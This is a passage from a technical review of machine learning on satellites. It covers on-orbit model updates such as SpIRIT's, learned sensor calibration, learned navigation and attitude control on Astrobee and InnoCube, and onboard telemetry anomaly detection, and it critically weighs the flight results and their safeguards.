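A contest that ESA organised for its OPS-SAT satellite went less well. The 41 teams received just ten labelled patches of raw imagery for each of eight classes, along with some unlabelled images. Izzo and colleagues report that the winning model recognised 89% of the ice patches but only half of the rivers. More labels can't always help. In tests on simulated images, Φ-Sat-2's detector scored an F1 of only 3.3% on oil spills, partly because the camera lacks the short-wave infrared bands that make oil easier to distinguish from water. The team dropped oil spills when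 they retrained the detector.

### The SpIRIT update

SpIRIT, the Australian nanosatellite, could not easily do this. A full image is 6 to 7 MB, and the satellite's AI computer was allowed to downlink about 1 MB a day, so ten training images would have taken at least two months to download. In *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026) describe leaving the images aboard and sending up labels instead.

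Their cloud classifier had about 2.5 million parameters, and they trained it before launch on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles. It correctly classified only 42% of 128 images that SpIRIT took in orbit. The team labeled 95 of those images cloudy, so always answering "cloudy" would have scored 74%. Adjusting the threshold raised the classifier's score to 57%, but no threshold could fix its ranking of the images from clear to cloudy, which was hardly better than chance.

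The update went as follows:

1. The satellite sent down each image's time, position and cloud score.
2. Software on the ground looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around that position in a historical weather dataset. If the average was above 20%, it labelled the image cloudy.
3. If the 36 values varied too much, a person labelled the image from a thumbnail. This happened for 27 of the 128 images.
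4. The team chose the ten images on which the classifier and the weather data disagreed most, and sent up their labels.
5. The satellite's Jetson Nano computer went through the ten images five times and adjusted only the network's last layer.

The satellite then ran the new version on 20 other images, and the team compared the answers with those of the old version:

| Classifier | Cloudy images recognised | Clear images recognised | Total correct |
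|---|---|---|---|
| Before, original threshold | 1 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 20 |
| Before, adjusted threshold | 7 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 8 of 20 |
| After the update | 17 of 17 | 2 of 3 | 19 of 20 |
| Always answering "cloudy" | 17 of 17 | 0 of 3 | 17 of 20 |

The last row, which is not from the team, shows that the updated classifier got only two more images right than a program that ignores the image, so the rise from 10% to 95% is less impressive than it sounds. The team had planned to test 118 images, but spacecraft faults ended the mission soon after the first 20, and the other 98 results were lost. Weather data supplied 16 of the 20 test labels and had also guided the training, so the test partly measured agreement with that source.

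The direction of the change is puzzling too. All ten training images had the label "clear", yet the classifier became much readier to answer "cloudy". Let **f** be the list of numbers that the fixed layers produce for a training image, **g** the list for another image, *p* the estimated probability that the training image is cloudy, and *η* the step size. In ordinary gradient descent, one step on a clear image changes the other image's cloud score by

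−*ηp*(**f** · **g** + 1)

This lowers the score unless **f** · **g** is below −1, which means the two lists point in strongly opposed directions. That may be true of clear and cloudy scenes, and the team's training method also rescales each step. But they do not explain the shift, and it would take many more images to show that the classifier had learned to recognise clouds.

The SpIRIT flight showed that a nanosatellite can retrain part of a network on its own images with very little communication. An earlier satellite, ION SCV 004, had trained a small classifier in orbit, but on data that engineers had labelled before launch. SpIRIT's ten labels used almost no uplink. The thumbnails required more data. At about 500 KB each, 27 of them would use two weeks of the downlink allowance. Joukhadar and colleagues do not report how much energy the training took.

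Most of the safeguards limited how much an update could change the model. People on the ground approved the labels, each update could use at most ten images, and most of the network stayed fixed. The ground team also kept records of the models and commands, and compared both versions of the model on the same images. Deciding how operators should approve an update is a wider problem of testing and control.

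### Learning the calibration itself

In the examples so far, a model adapts to an imperfect sensor. Other researchers have trained networks to estimate the sensor's error directly.

*Auto-Calibration of Remote Sensing Solar Telescopes with Deep Learning* (Neuberg, Bose and colleagues, 2019) presents a neural network that estimates how much sensitivity a telescope aboard NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory has lost over time. Scientists normally measure this loss by launching a rocket roughly every two years with a near-copy of another of the observatory's instruments. The network instead uses patterns in the telescope's own images at several wavelengths. The idea is that a bright region on the Sun has a recognisable structure even when the telescope records it too faintly. In a follow-up, *Multi-Channel Auto-Calibration for the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly using Machine Learning* (2020), the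 researchers checked the network's estimates against the rocket calibrations. The method would be more useful on a deep-space probe, where no rocket can provide a comparison, but its estimates could not be checked in this way.

For magnetometers, *Macaw* (2022) describes a network that learns the disturbances caused by a satellite's other equipment, using a model of the Earth's magnetic field as the reference. The LeLaR team used machine learning on telemetry to refine their estimates of gyroscope bias and the satellite's own magnetism. Operators usually refine these estimates with classical methods.

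In *Machine Learning-Based Evaluation of Attitude Sensor Characteristics Using Microsatellite Flight Data*, Sakamoto (2026) trained a network to estimate attitude from Sun sensors and magnetometers, with star sensors and a precise gyroscope as the reference. On a pass kept out of training, the error was 2 to 3 degrees, compared with about 7 for a standard calculation. The test covered only one pass, and the mission had already ended.

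All of these methods used data from real spacecraft, but none is reported to have recalibrated a satellite while running on board. The closest example comes from an aircraft. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026) tests a network that keeps correcting a magnetometer while the aircraft navigates by magnetic field. On one flight line, the network reduced the position error from 46 to 42 metres without prior training, and from 45 to 36 metres with it.

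### Adapting to a fault by mistake

Each of these methods needs a reference outside the sensor. If every pixel value in an image falls by 10%, the scene may be darker or the camera less sensitive, and the image alone may not show which. Stars, a rocket flight or a model of the magnetic field can reveal whether the sensor has changed because they provide values that don't depend on it.

A satellite that adapts without such a reference may learn to treat a fault as normal. Suppose it regularly retrains an anomaly detector on its latest images, assuming that most of them are normal, while a film of dirt slowly darkens one corner of the lens. At first the detector flags the corner as anomalous, but after a few updates it accepts the darkness. The false alarms that would have alerted operators to the dirt stop, and the detector may also miss a dark patch of algae in that corner.

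The SpIRIT team had weather data as an independent reference, but its procedure could still have hidden a camera fault. If a fault had made clear scenes look cloudy, those images would have disagreed most with the weather data, and the team would have picked them for training. Where the weather was uniformly clear, the software would have labelled them clear without anyone looking at a thumbnail. The classifier would then have learned to call the faulty images clear.

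Engineers can't find such a mistake in deleted images, so *Orbit-AWARE* proposes that they verify a suspect model's recovery before letting it choose again which images to keep or discard. A satellite could also photograph a stable target, such as the Moon or a well-studied desert, before each update. If the counts have changed more than the lighting can explain, engineers should correct the gain or look for a fault before retraining the model.

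## Navigation and attitude control with learned software

A satellite with well-calibrated sensors still has to work out where it is and which way it is facing, and then turn or move. Engineers solved most of this problem decades ago without machine learning, so a learned method has to compete with software that already works well.

### What conventional methods already do

A spacecraft may need to know its orbit, attitude and relative pose. Its orbit is its position and velocity. Its attitude is its orientation, usually relative to the stars or the Earth. Its relative pose is its position and orientation relative to another object, such as a satellite it is about to dock with.

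In low Earth orbit, a GPS receiver typically gives the position to within several metres, and a star tracker gives the attitude to within about a hundredth of a degree. A Kalman filter combines these measurements over time. It predicts the next state from the laws of motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. These methods leave little for a neural network to improve. *Accelerating AI and Computer Vision for Satellite Pose Estimation* (Leon, Minaidis and colleagues, 2023) cites a network that identified stars with 99.08% accuracy on a Myriad 2 chip, using about 1 watt, but star trackers already identify stars with ordinary pattern matching.

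To turn, most satellites use reaction wheels. A motor spins a wheel one way, and the satellite turns the other way. The usual controller is proportional-derivative (PD), which on one axis means

torque = −*k*ₚ × attitude error − *k*_d × rotation rate

A proportional-derivative controller uses one term to turn the satellite towards its target and another to slow it as it arrives. Engineers can analyse such a controller mathematically before launch, but Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in a paper on APIARY, a robot-control experiment on the space station, explain that this safety often reduces performance. Cautious controllers treat the flexing solar panels and sloshing fuel of large spacecraft as disturbances, and a big turn can take from tens of minutes to hours.

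Learned software is more useful where the usual sensors and methods work poorly. A dead satellite has no docking markers or working radio, and it may be tumbling. GPS doesn't work inside the space station, in deep space or where somebody is jamming the signal. Planning a path around obstacles can take more computation than a flight processor can finish in time.

### Finding the pose of another spacecraft

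A camera can measure the pose of a satellite that does not cooperate. A typical program has four steps:

1. A neural network finds the target in the image, and the software cuts out that part.
2. A second network marks keypoints, such as the corners of a solar panel, whose places on the target engineers know from a 3D model.
3. A geometric solver searches for the pose that would put the keypoints where the network marked them.
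4. A filter combines the result with earlier ones and rejects impossible jumps.

The solver relies on perspective. For a panel that faces the camera,

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a panel 2 metres wide appears 100 pixels wide at 20 metres and 80 pixels wide at 25 metres. But the panel also appears about 80 pixels wide at 20 metres if it is turned by 37 degrees. Two points are therefore not enough to distinguish distance from rotation, and the solver needs at least four to find a unique pose in general. Extra points also help reveal errors, because no pose will fit all the points well if the network has misplaced a corner.

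Some networks skip the second and third steps and calculate the pose directly from the image, an approach called regression. This is simpler, but the software then has no set of points whose fit it can check.

Either kind of network needs thousands of training images with known poses. Almost nobody has that many photographs of a particular satellite in orbit, so teams render them from a 3D model. Rendered images may lack the glare of crumpled foil, the completely black shadows or the damage a dead satellite has accumulated over the years. This is another case of distribution shift, and engineers try to reduce it by varying the lighting and adding noise in training. They can also photograph a mock-up under a bright lamp, although it will still differ from the real satellite.

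Leon and colleagues tested UrsoNet, a direct-regression network, on a Myriad X on the ground. They trained it on 4,000 rendered images of a Soyuz spacecraft and tested it on 500 others. The chip took 374 milliseconds per image at about 2 watts, using roughly 0.75 joules. The average error was 0.7 metres in position and 8.7 degrees in orientation on the easier of two image sets, and 1.2 metres and 14.8 degrees on the harder one.

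An error of nearly 15 degrees can misplace a point 5 metres from the target's centre by 1.3 metres, which is far too much for docking. A faster chip would not help much, because a target tumbling at 5 degrees per second turns less than 2 degrees while the Myriad X analyses an image, which is much smaller than the network's own error.

The team therefore used the network only to find the first pose. A conventional program then compared edges in each new image with edges predicted from the 3D model and adjusted the pose until they matched. This program took 218 to 341 milliseconds per image on the same chip and kept the position error below 0.5 metres, losing track in only a few images. The network can supply the reasonable starting pose that the program needs, but Leon and colleagues had not yet built the software to detect when tracking is lost and switch back to the network.

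Leon, Minaidis and colleagues (2024), in *MPAI*, ran UrsoNet on several accelerators, again on the ground and with the easier rendered images:

| Hardware | Position error | Orientation error | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad X (16-bit) | 0.69 m | 8.7° | 252 ms |
| Coral Edge TPU (8-bit) | 0.66 m | 7.6° | 187 ms |
| Network engine on an FPGA (8-bit) | 0.96 m | 9.3° | 66 ms |
| FPGA engine and Myriad X together | 0.68 m | 7.3° | 92 ms |

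In the last row, the FPGA runs the many layers that extract features from the image, and the Myriad X runs the final layers, which calculate the pose and are more sensitive to rounding. The combination is nearly as accurate as the original software, which had errors of 0.63 metres and 7.2 degrees. Accuracy depends on more than numerical precision, though, since the 8-bit Coral chip was more accurate than the 16-bit Myriad X. The paper gives no power figures for these runs, and a CubeSat might not be able to power both chips.

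### Learned proposals and learned commands

In that system, UrsoNet supplies a starting point for a conventional program. A network can do the same for a program that plans movements, or it can send its output directly to the wheels or thrusters.

A bad starting point from the network usually only wastes time, because the conventional solver still has to find a path that meets every constraint. If the network commands the thrusters, a bad output moves the spacecraft, and a separate monitor has to detect the error and intervene.

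Other designs combine learned and conventional control. Whitney and Melville (2025) developed a learned agent for a three-unit CubeSat that chooses high-level actions, such as turning the solar panels towards the Sun, and leaves the movement to conventional control. An earlier project on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite used a network to add corrections to a conventional controller's commands, but according to *LeLaR*, the project's full closed-loop control never went beyond simulation and ground tests. Capping the corrections would leave the conventional controller with most of the authority.

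*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers that cover all these arrangements. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions in a simulator and gradually learns to favour those that earn a higher score. The review found that most of the evidence still comes from simulation and that the reported advantages depend on which conventional method the researchers chose for comparison. Both warnings apply to the few flight tests.

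### Stanford's starting guesses for Astrobee

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 cm wide, that flies inside the space station by blowing air. On 13 February 2025, a team from Stanford University used it to test learned proposals. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, describe the task as finding the path that minimises

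Σ **u**ₜᵀ*R***u**ₜ

Here **u**ₜ is the list of forces and torques at time *t*, and *R* sets how much each counts. The path must also obey the laws of motion, stay within limits on speed and force, and avoid obstacles.

Obstacles make the problem hard because paths to the left and right of an obstacle may both be good, while the path halfway between them hits it. The solver, GuSTO, starts with a guess and replaces the problem with a simpler one that is accurate near that guess. It solves the simpler problem, uses the solution as the next guess, and repeats. If a path still breaks a constraint, GuSTO increases the penalty for doing so, and it reports failure if the penalty passes a set maximum.

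GuSTO normally uses a straight line as its initial guess. The team trained a network on about 13,000 solved problems to supply a better one. The network takes 20 numbers that describe the start, the goal and one obstacle, and outputs the 76 coefficients of 19 smooth curves for the robot's motion and the forces it needs.

Astrobee flew 18 trajectories in a four-hour session, and the team ran the planner with both kinds of start. These are the average planning times:

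| Type of path | Straight-line start | Learned start |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Movement with rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

The network roughly halved planning time on hard problems similar to those it was trained on. Without rotation or obstacles, a straight line is already a good starting guess. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network's path often went straight through them, and the solver had to repair it. On average, the learned start saved 7.3 seconds with a familiar obstacle and added 1.5 seconds with an unfamiliar one, so it would save time overall if more than about one obstacle in six were familiar. That threshold is approximate because the results for unfamiliar obstacles varied widely.

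The averages that Banerjee and colleagues report suggest that the two starts sometimes led to different final paths, although the team says the final paths were the same. On average, paths from the learned start scored 32% lower (better) on the formula above with familiar obstacles, but 12% higher with unfamiliar ones. The solver guarantees neither the best path nor the same path from every start, so a learned proposal can affect which valid path the robot takes.

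A conventional change, such as using fewer time steps or accepting less precise solutions, might also save more time than the network. The team divided paths into up to 800 time steps and demanded very precise solutions because Astrobee's controller requires the robot to follow its plan closely. With these settings, the solver needed hundreds or thousands of iterations. In the team's earlier work, with at most 100 time steps and looser requirements, it needed only 10 to 100.

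Several safeguards could have stopped a bad plan. GuSTO checked the constraints, Astrobee's usual controller flew the path, the software could abort if the robot lost track of its position, and operators were ready to take over. The obstacles were virtual, so the robot could not have hit them. The main remaining danger was a wrong position estimate, because the robot could then hit a wall even if the planned path avoided it. Position estimates did become a problem in parts of the module with few visual features.

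### The Naval Research Laboratory's direct control of Astrobee

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory gave a network much more control over the same type of robot. The network received the errors in position and orientation and the robot's speeds, and it output the force and torque to apply. The team had trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a score that rose as the robot approached its goal and fell if it moved too fast. They varied the goals and, in some experiments, the robot's mass.

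The test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres. Astrobee undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre, and twice flew to a point in front of the dock and tried to dock. The first attempt failed when the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold and the software automatically switched to Astrobee's normal controller, which held the robot still. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked while the station was out of contact with the ground.

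Chapin and colleagues could not determine why the first attempt failed, but they suspect the robot's position estimate was at fault. If they are right, a conventional controller might have failed too. The fallback worked because the old controller could hold the robot still, which is safe inside the station. A spacecraft about to collide with its target would also need a safe way to back off.

The normal controller generally performed better than the network. In simulation and ground tests, the robot drifted sideways and turned under the network's control when it should have moved straight. The flight comparison is less fair, because the team compared the network's real undocking with an ideal simulation of the normal controller. The network still met Astrobee's standard for completing a manoeuvre.

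The team mainly hopes for robustness to conditions that engineers did not expect. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that a network from the same project coped with changes in the robot's mass during tests on a table on the ground, but that there was no time to repeat the test on the station.

### InnoCube's learned attitude controller

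In late 2025, the University of Würzburg tested a neural network that directly commanded the reaction wheels of a free-flying satellite, a 4.2 kg three-unit CubeSat called InnoCube. Once a second, the network takes 39 numbers, including the attitude error, rotation rates and wheel speeds, and calculates a torque for each of the three wheels. The calculation takes 38 milliseconds on a 40 MHz microcontroller and the network's file is only about 105 KB, so even IPEX might have been able to run a network like this.

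The team trained the network entirely in simulation. The last round of training ran for a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of flight. They varied the satellite's mass distribution by up to 15% on each axis and added noise to the simulated sensors, so that the network would not depend on one exact model of the satellite.

The real satellite still behaved differently from the simulator. After the wheels were switched on, some ignored commands for up to 20 seconds, and their speed readings sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The team left these faults out of the simulator to test whether the network could handle them.

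An earlier version first turned the satellite on 30 October. In December, the team compared the final version with InnoCube's PD controller. A manoeuvre counted as a success if the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds:

| Test | Learned controller | PD controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven manoeuvres, mostly the same 120° turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Six different manoeuvres | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

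Each test fitted into 15 minutes. In the first, the network took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. The PD controller took 66 to 74 seconds in the three manoeuvres it completed, so the network's advantage was that it held the final attitude more accurately.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the PD controller was a weak baseline. Its strictest task was to point a reflector to within 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned it for high accuracy. Its published settings suggest a specific cause for the difference. Most of its error was in rotation around the satellite's long axis, where *k*ₚ was only about a fifth as large as on the other axes. At an error of 1 degree on that axis, the controller would command a torque of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ newton metres, about half the smallest torque in the team's final simulation of the wheels (1.5 × 10⁻⁵).

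If the real wheel does not respond to commands below the minimum torque, the PD controller would have no effect until the error passed about 2 degrees. This fits the results well, since the team had to relax the limit to 1.8 degrees in one test and 2.0 in the other before every PD manoeuvre succeeded. Training included the minimum torque, so the network could learn to work around it. An engineer might have fixed the PD controller's problem by raising *k*ₚ or adding an integral term, which builds up the command while an error remains.

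The 1-degree figure is also based on the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, and in these tests the software calculated its attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings. Any uncorrected gyroscope bias would have slowly turned the satellite away from its target without appearing in the results. This affects both controllers equally, so the comparison still holds, but the tests do not show that the satellite pointed to within 1 degree of a real target.

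A set of programmed rules called the Safety Cage limited the harm a bad command could do. It capped the speed of the wheels, which also limits how fast they can spin the satellite. If everything starts at rest,

satellite's rotation rate = wheel speed × wheel's moment of inertia / satellite's moment of inertia

At the permitted speeds, the wheels can turn InnoCube at up to 12 degrees per second on two axes and 24 on the long axis. The satellite's limit is 20, so the Safety Cage also monitored the rotation rate and would have switched the controller off if it went over. InnoCube can tumble safely because it has solar panels on all four long sides. The network never triggered a shutdown, so the tests did not show how well one would have worked.

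### Two tests in 2026 with few published figures

In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit and without human intervention. AFRL (2026) says that the network steered the satellite precisely and avoided hazardous conditions, but gives no pointing error, number of manoeuvres or comparison with another controller. A watchdog and programmed guardrails on the satellite ran in "shadow mode", recording how they would have responded without intervening. AFRL doesn't say what else could have stopped a bad command.

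A month later, three US companies reported a longer test with a different division of work. According to Shield AI (2026), its Hivemind software ran on a NOVI Space satellite and planned for a group of six satellites, five of them simulated. The software had to balance image requests against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. In 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands, about one every eight minutes.

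Software called SAFE, from the simulation company Sedaro, had to approve each command first. Sedaro had already run SAFE on a NOVI satellite. SAFE uses an onboard simulator of the spacecraft to predict, for example, whether taking a picture would drain the battery too far. Unlike Stanford's solver, which repairs a bad proposal, a check of this kind mainly approves or rejects. The satellite therefore needs a safe fallback after a rejection, and the simulator has to be accurate enough for SAFE to detect bad commands.

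Shield AI does not say how many commands SAFE rejected. If it rejected none, the test provides little evidence of how well SAFE catches mistakes. The 24-hour run also has no baseline, such as the number of pictures a conventional scheduler would have taken. In a second experiment, Sedaro's software raised the satellite's success rate in starting contacts through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points, but the announcement does not mention Hivemind in that result. It also does not specify how much of Hivemind is learned, so the test is better evidence for onboard autonomy than for machine learning.

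### When classical control is good enough

For most small satellites, classical control is good enough. A mission that only has to keep its camera pointed at the ground would gain little from a network and would spend more on testing. The flight results support this view. The Naval Research Laboratory's network did worse than the controller it replaced, and InnoCube's network beat a controller that an engineer could probably have improved. The Würzburg team presents its method as an addition to established control theory.

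Planning is a stronger case, because Stanford measured a gain there and kept the conventional solver. Saving seven seconds could matter to a spacecraft that has to find a new path around a tumbling satellite, though it matters little to a robot with hours to spare. The team suggests that software could recognise unfamiliar problems and use the ordinary starting point for them. If the recognition worked, this would avoid most of the lost time.

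Supporters of learned commands also cite shorter development time. Chapin and colleagues say that a skilled operator needs hours to days to prepare and verify one operation for a satellite-servicing robot, whereas they can train a new behaviour in minutes to hours. But the operator's time includes verification, which a network also needs. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot yet verify a network as formally as a conventional controller.

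Learned control might be most useful when the engineers' model of the spacecraft becomes wrong, such as after a thruster fails or the spacecraft grips an object of unknown mass. A fair test would compare a neural network with a well-tuned adaptive controller, a conventional type that adjusts its own settings in flight. Astrobee could run this test inside the station by picking up objects whose mass is not programmed into either controller.

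## Detecting faults aboard

A satellite has to detect a failed thruster before it can adapt to the failure. The evidence is in its telemetry, the regular readings of temperatures, voltages, currents, wheel speeds and other signs of its condition.

### Limits, rules and safe mode

Engineers set an allowed range for most sensor readings. If a battery should stay between 0 and 40°C, the flight software might raise an alarm after three readings in a row above 40. This wait, called a confirmation time, prevents one noisy measurement from triggering a response. A rule then sets the response, such as switching off a heater. If no rule fits or the fault is serious, the satellite enters safe mode. It stops observing, switches off non-essential equipment, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from its operators.

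Engineers call the whole process fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Suppose a satellite turns more slowly than its computer commanded. Detection means noticing the mismatch, isolation means working out whether a reaction wheel is weak or a gyroscope is misreading, and recovery means switching to a spare. Misidentifying the faulty part can do more harm than the fault itself, because the satellite may switch off the part that works. In the ground test, RadPC's voter similarly kept rejecting the only healthy processor.

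Most learned systems only detect anomalies, and they are meant to find the ones that fixed limits miss. Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning detects anomalies in OPS-SAT telemetry*, distinguish three kinds. A point anomaly lies outside the normal range, so a limit catches it. A contextual anomaly is a value that would be normal at another time, such as a battery temperature of 24°C when the battery should have cooled to 11°C in the Earth's shadow. A collective anomaly is a sequence that is abnormal as a whole, such as a temperature that stops changing.

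### What a detector gains by being aboard

Operators can already run fault detectors on the ground, with bigger computers and years of records, but they often receive only part of the telemetry. If a sensor takes ten readings a second and the satellite sends down one a minute, a five-second surge in current has a one in twelve chance of appearing in the downlinked data. An onboard detector can examine all 600 readings from each minute.

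Onboard fault detection can also act before the next contact with the ground, which may be hours away. A simple current monitor is a better defence against a latch-up than more elaborate analysis, but slower faults, such as a wheel bearing starting to overheat, leave time for that analysis.

A fault detector can be useful even if it can't act on what it detects. It can mark the minutes around a suspected fault so that the satellite keeps the full recording and sends it to the ground first.

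### Predicting normal telemetry

The most common learned method trains a model on normal telemetry, with no examples of faults, to predict the next readings from recent ones. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is the residual, and a large residual raises an alarm. The battery above read 24°C, well within the fixed limits, but the model would predict 11°C, giving a residual of 13°C.

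An autoencoder reconstructs readings instead of predicting them. It compresses a window of telemetry into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the window from that list. It learns to do this well for normal data and usually does it badly for unfamiliar patterns. For *L* readings from each of *F* channels, the anomaly score is the average squared error:

*s* = (1 / *LF*) Σ (actual value − rebuilt value)²

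Averaging can hide a fault that affects one channel. If the readings are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and one channel out of 58 is wrong by three standard deviations for the whole window, the score rises by only 9/58, or about 0.16.

The threshold matters as much as the model. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, retrain their detector every month on the previous month's data. They take the score *u* that 2% of windows exceed, fit a curve to the scores above it, and use the curve to find the score that only 1% should exceed. In the simplest case, the new threshold is

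*T* = *u* + *σ* log(0.02 / 0.01)

where *σ* describes how quickly high scores become rarer. The software then smooths the threshold and lets it change by at most 5% a month.

Updating the threshold adjusts for ordinary changes in the spacecraft, but it may also lead the system to treat a slow fault such as bearing wear as normal, as happened with the image detector and its dirty lens. Even at 5% a month, the threshold could rise by 80% in a year.

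### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms can outnumber real ones by even more than in the oil-spill example, because faults are rarer. Suppose a satellite analyses its telemetry in one-minute windows, of which one in 10,000 is anomalous. The detector flags 99% of anomalous windows and 1% of normal ones. If *p* is the share of anomalous windows, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

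share of alarms that are real = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

These numbers give 0.0098, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. In ten thousand minutes, or about a week, the satellite would have one real alarm and a hundred false ones. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change that proportion. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

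A confirmation time helps less than it might seem, because a manoeuvre that triggers a false alarm in one minute will probably trigger another in the next. Three in a row are therefore likely to occur more often than about once in two years, the rate if false alarms were independent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the satellite responds. If it only moves some telemetry to the front of the queue, it loses a little downlink. If it enters safe mode, its mission stops until operators have made contact, checked for a fault and restarted the equipment. If that takes a day, one false alarm a week uses up a seventh of the observing time, and a hundred a week would keep the satellite in safe mode permanently.

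*Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) reports that operators usually mind false alarms more than missed anomalies, because they can rely on the spacecraft's existing protections. This is a reason to use a learned detector alongside the fixed limits rather than in place of them.

### ESA's benchmark

The largest public test uses telemetry from two unnamed ESA missions. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes 1.55 billion readings from 176 channels over 17.5 years. Engineers labelled 844 events, but only about 150 are anomalies. Nearly all the others are "rare nominal events", which look odd but are harmless, such as manoeuvres the operators commanded.

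The main score combines precision *P* and recall *R*, counted by event:

F0.5 = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

The benchmark's score gives precision more weight than recall, and it lowers the precision of detectors that flag too much normal time. The best original result on six channels of Mission 1 was 0.786, from a version of Telemanom, a neural network that forecasts telemetry. Its precision was 0.999, but it found only 42% of the events, so a detector can score well and still miss many events.

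The best original scores on all channels were only 0.061 for Mission 1 and 0.241 for Mission 2. More channels give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. In September 2026, Alcarria and colleagues reached 0.700 and 0.698 without labels. The comparison is not exact, because they retrained every month, while the original detectors were trained once on the first half of the data. An industrial system they cite had scored lower on Mission 1, at 0.424, but higher on Mission 2, at 0.882.

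The new detector marked about a fifth of the normal readings in Mission 2 as anomalous, or about eight of the 40 months tested. Merging alarms less than six hours apart probably accounts for some of that. This false-alarm rate might be tolerable for an engineer reviewing telemetry, but not for a satellite that enters safe mode at each alarm. Alcarria and colleagues also chose a different type of model for each mission after studying that mission's complete record, which operators would not have in the second month of a flight.

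All these scores count rare nominal events as correct detections. That suits a test of whether software can find unusual patterns, but an onboard FDIR system has to distinguish a commanded reset from an unexpected one. Kotowski and colleagues found that no algorithm could accurately pick out the nine real anomalies in Mission 2's test data. For another detector, ESA (2024) requires that it learn to stop flagging a harmless event, such as a manoeuvre or an eclipse, after a single example. An onboard detector could also check the list of commands, though it should not ignore everything during a manoeuvre, since a wheel or thruster may well fail while in use.

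### The OPS-SAT data

Data from OPS-SAT, the three-unit CubeSat that ESA flew from 2019 to 2024, provide a smaller and messier test. Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024) published 2,123 short stretches of data from nine magnetometer and light-sensor channels in *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*. Engineers labelled 434 of them anomalous. Many of the stretches have gaps or change sampling rate partway, so the team described each one by 18 features, such as its variance and number of peaks.

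Of 30 methods, a small neural network trained on labelled examples did best, with an F1 score of 0.946. The best method that used no labels scored 0.726. In 529 test stretches, the network missed eight of 113 anomalies and raised four false alarms, so 96% of its alarms were real.

That figure depends on the unusually high share of anomalies in the data, about 20%. Four false alarms in 416 normal stretches is a rate of 1%, the same as in the worked example. If only one stretch in 10,000 were anomalous, about 1% of the network's alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate in routine use might be lower, because engineers picked these stretches for being interesting and ordinary telemetry is probably easier to classify. It might instead be higher, because the team divided the stretches between training and testing at random, so similar ones from the same period could end up in both sets.

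### Detectors in orbit and on the ground

A version of this detector ran aboard OPS-SAT. KP Labs' *On-board anomaly detection from the OPS-SAT telemetry using deep learning* (2022) describes a random forest working on hand-designed features, although its title refers to deep learning. The telemetry's irregularity would have made forecasting difficult. The forest needed little memory, and the satellite spent more time collecting the readings than analysing them. The detector gave suspicious stretches of telemetry priority for downlink and left any response to the operators.

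The flight showed that a CubeSat can run such a detector in nearly real time, but not how often the detector is right in orbit. The published precision of 0.929 and recall of 0.897 come from a labelled test set, and KP Labs give no count of real and false alarms during the flight. The other detector known to have flown, Radshield's latch-up monitor, had not caught a real fault by the time its makers reported on it.

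Most other work has stayed on the ground. Goetze and colleagues scored 0.927 on Mission 1's six channels with a forecasting network, then searched for a smaller design that would fit a CubeSat. The smaller network scored 0.888 and needed 59 KB of working memory instead of about 2 MB. Precision stayed above 99%, but recall, the share of events detected, fell from 72% to 62%. Koch, Krstova and colleagues (2023), in *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System*, describe a system that Airbus built for flight but that may not have flown. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026) lists detectors that researchers tested on a simulated satellite or a laboratory model.

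Simulated faults can make a detector look better than it is. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on real telemetry from four reaction wheels and added five kinds of artificial disturbance. The detector scored a disturbed window higher than a normal one 100% of the time for every kind when all the wheels were disturbed, and 97% of the time for a constant offset on one wheel. But each disturbance had as much energy as the normal signal, whereas a worn bearing may at first change the readings by only a few percent.

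The same team's software goes beyond detection by grouping the network's internal values into clusters and using them to estimate what kind of disturbance occurred and on which wheel. This is a step towards isolation, and it gives operators a reason for the alarm that they can check. The team set the false-alarm rate below one in 1,000, which is strict for a neural network. But if one window in 10,000 were anomalous, a rate of one in 1,000 would still make ten out of eleven alarms false.

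### ASTREA: from watching to responding

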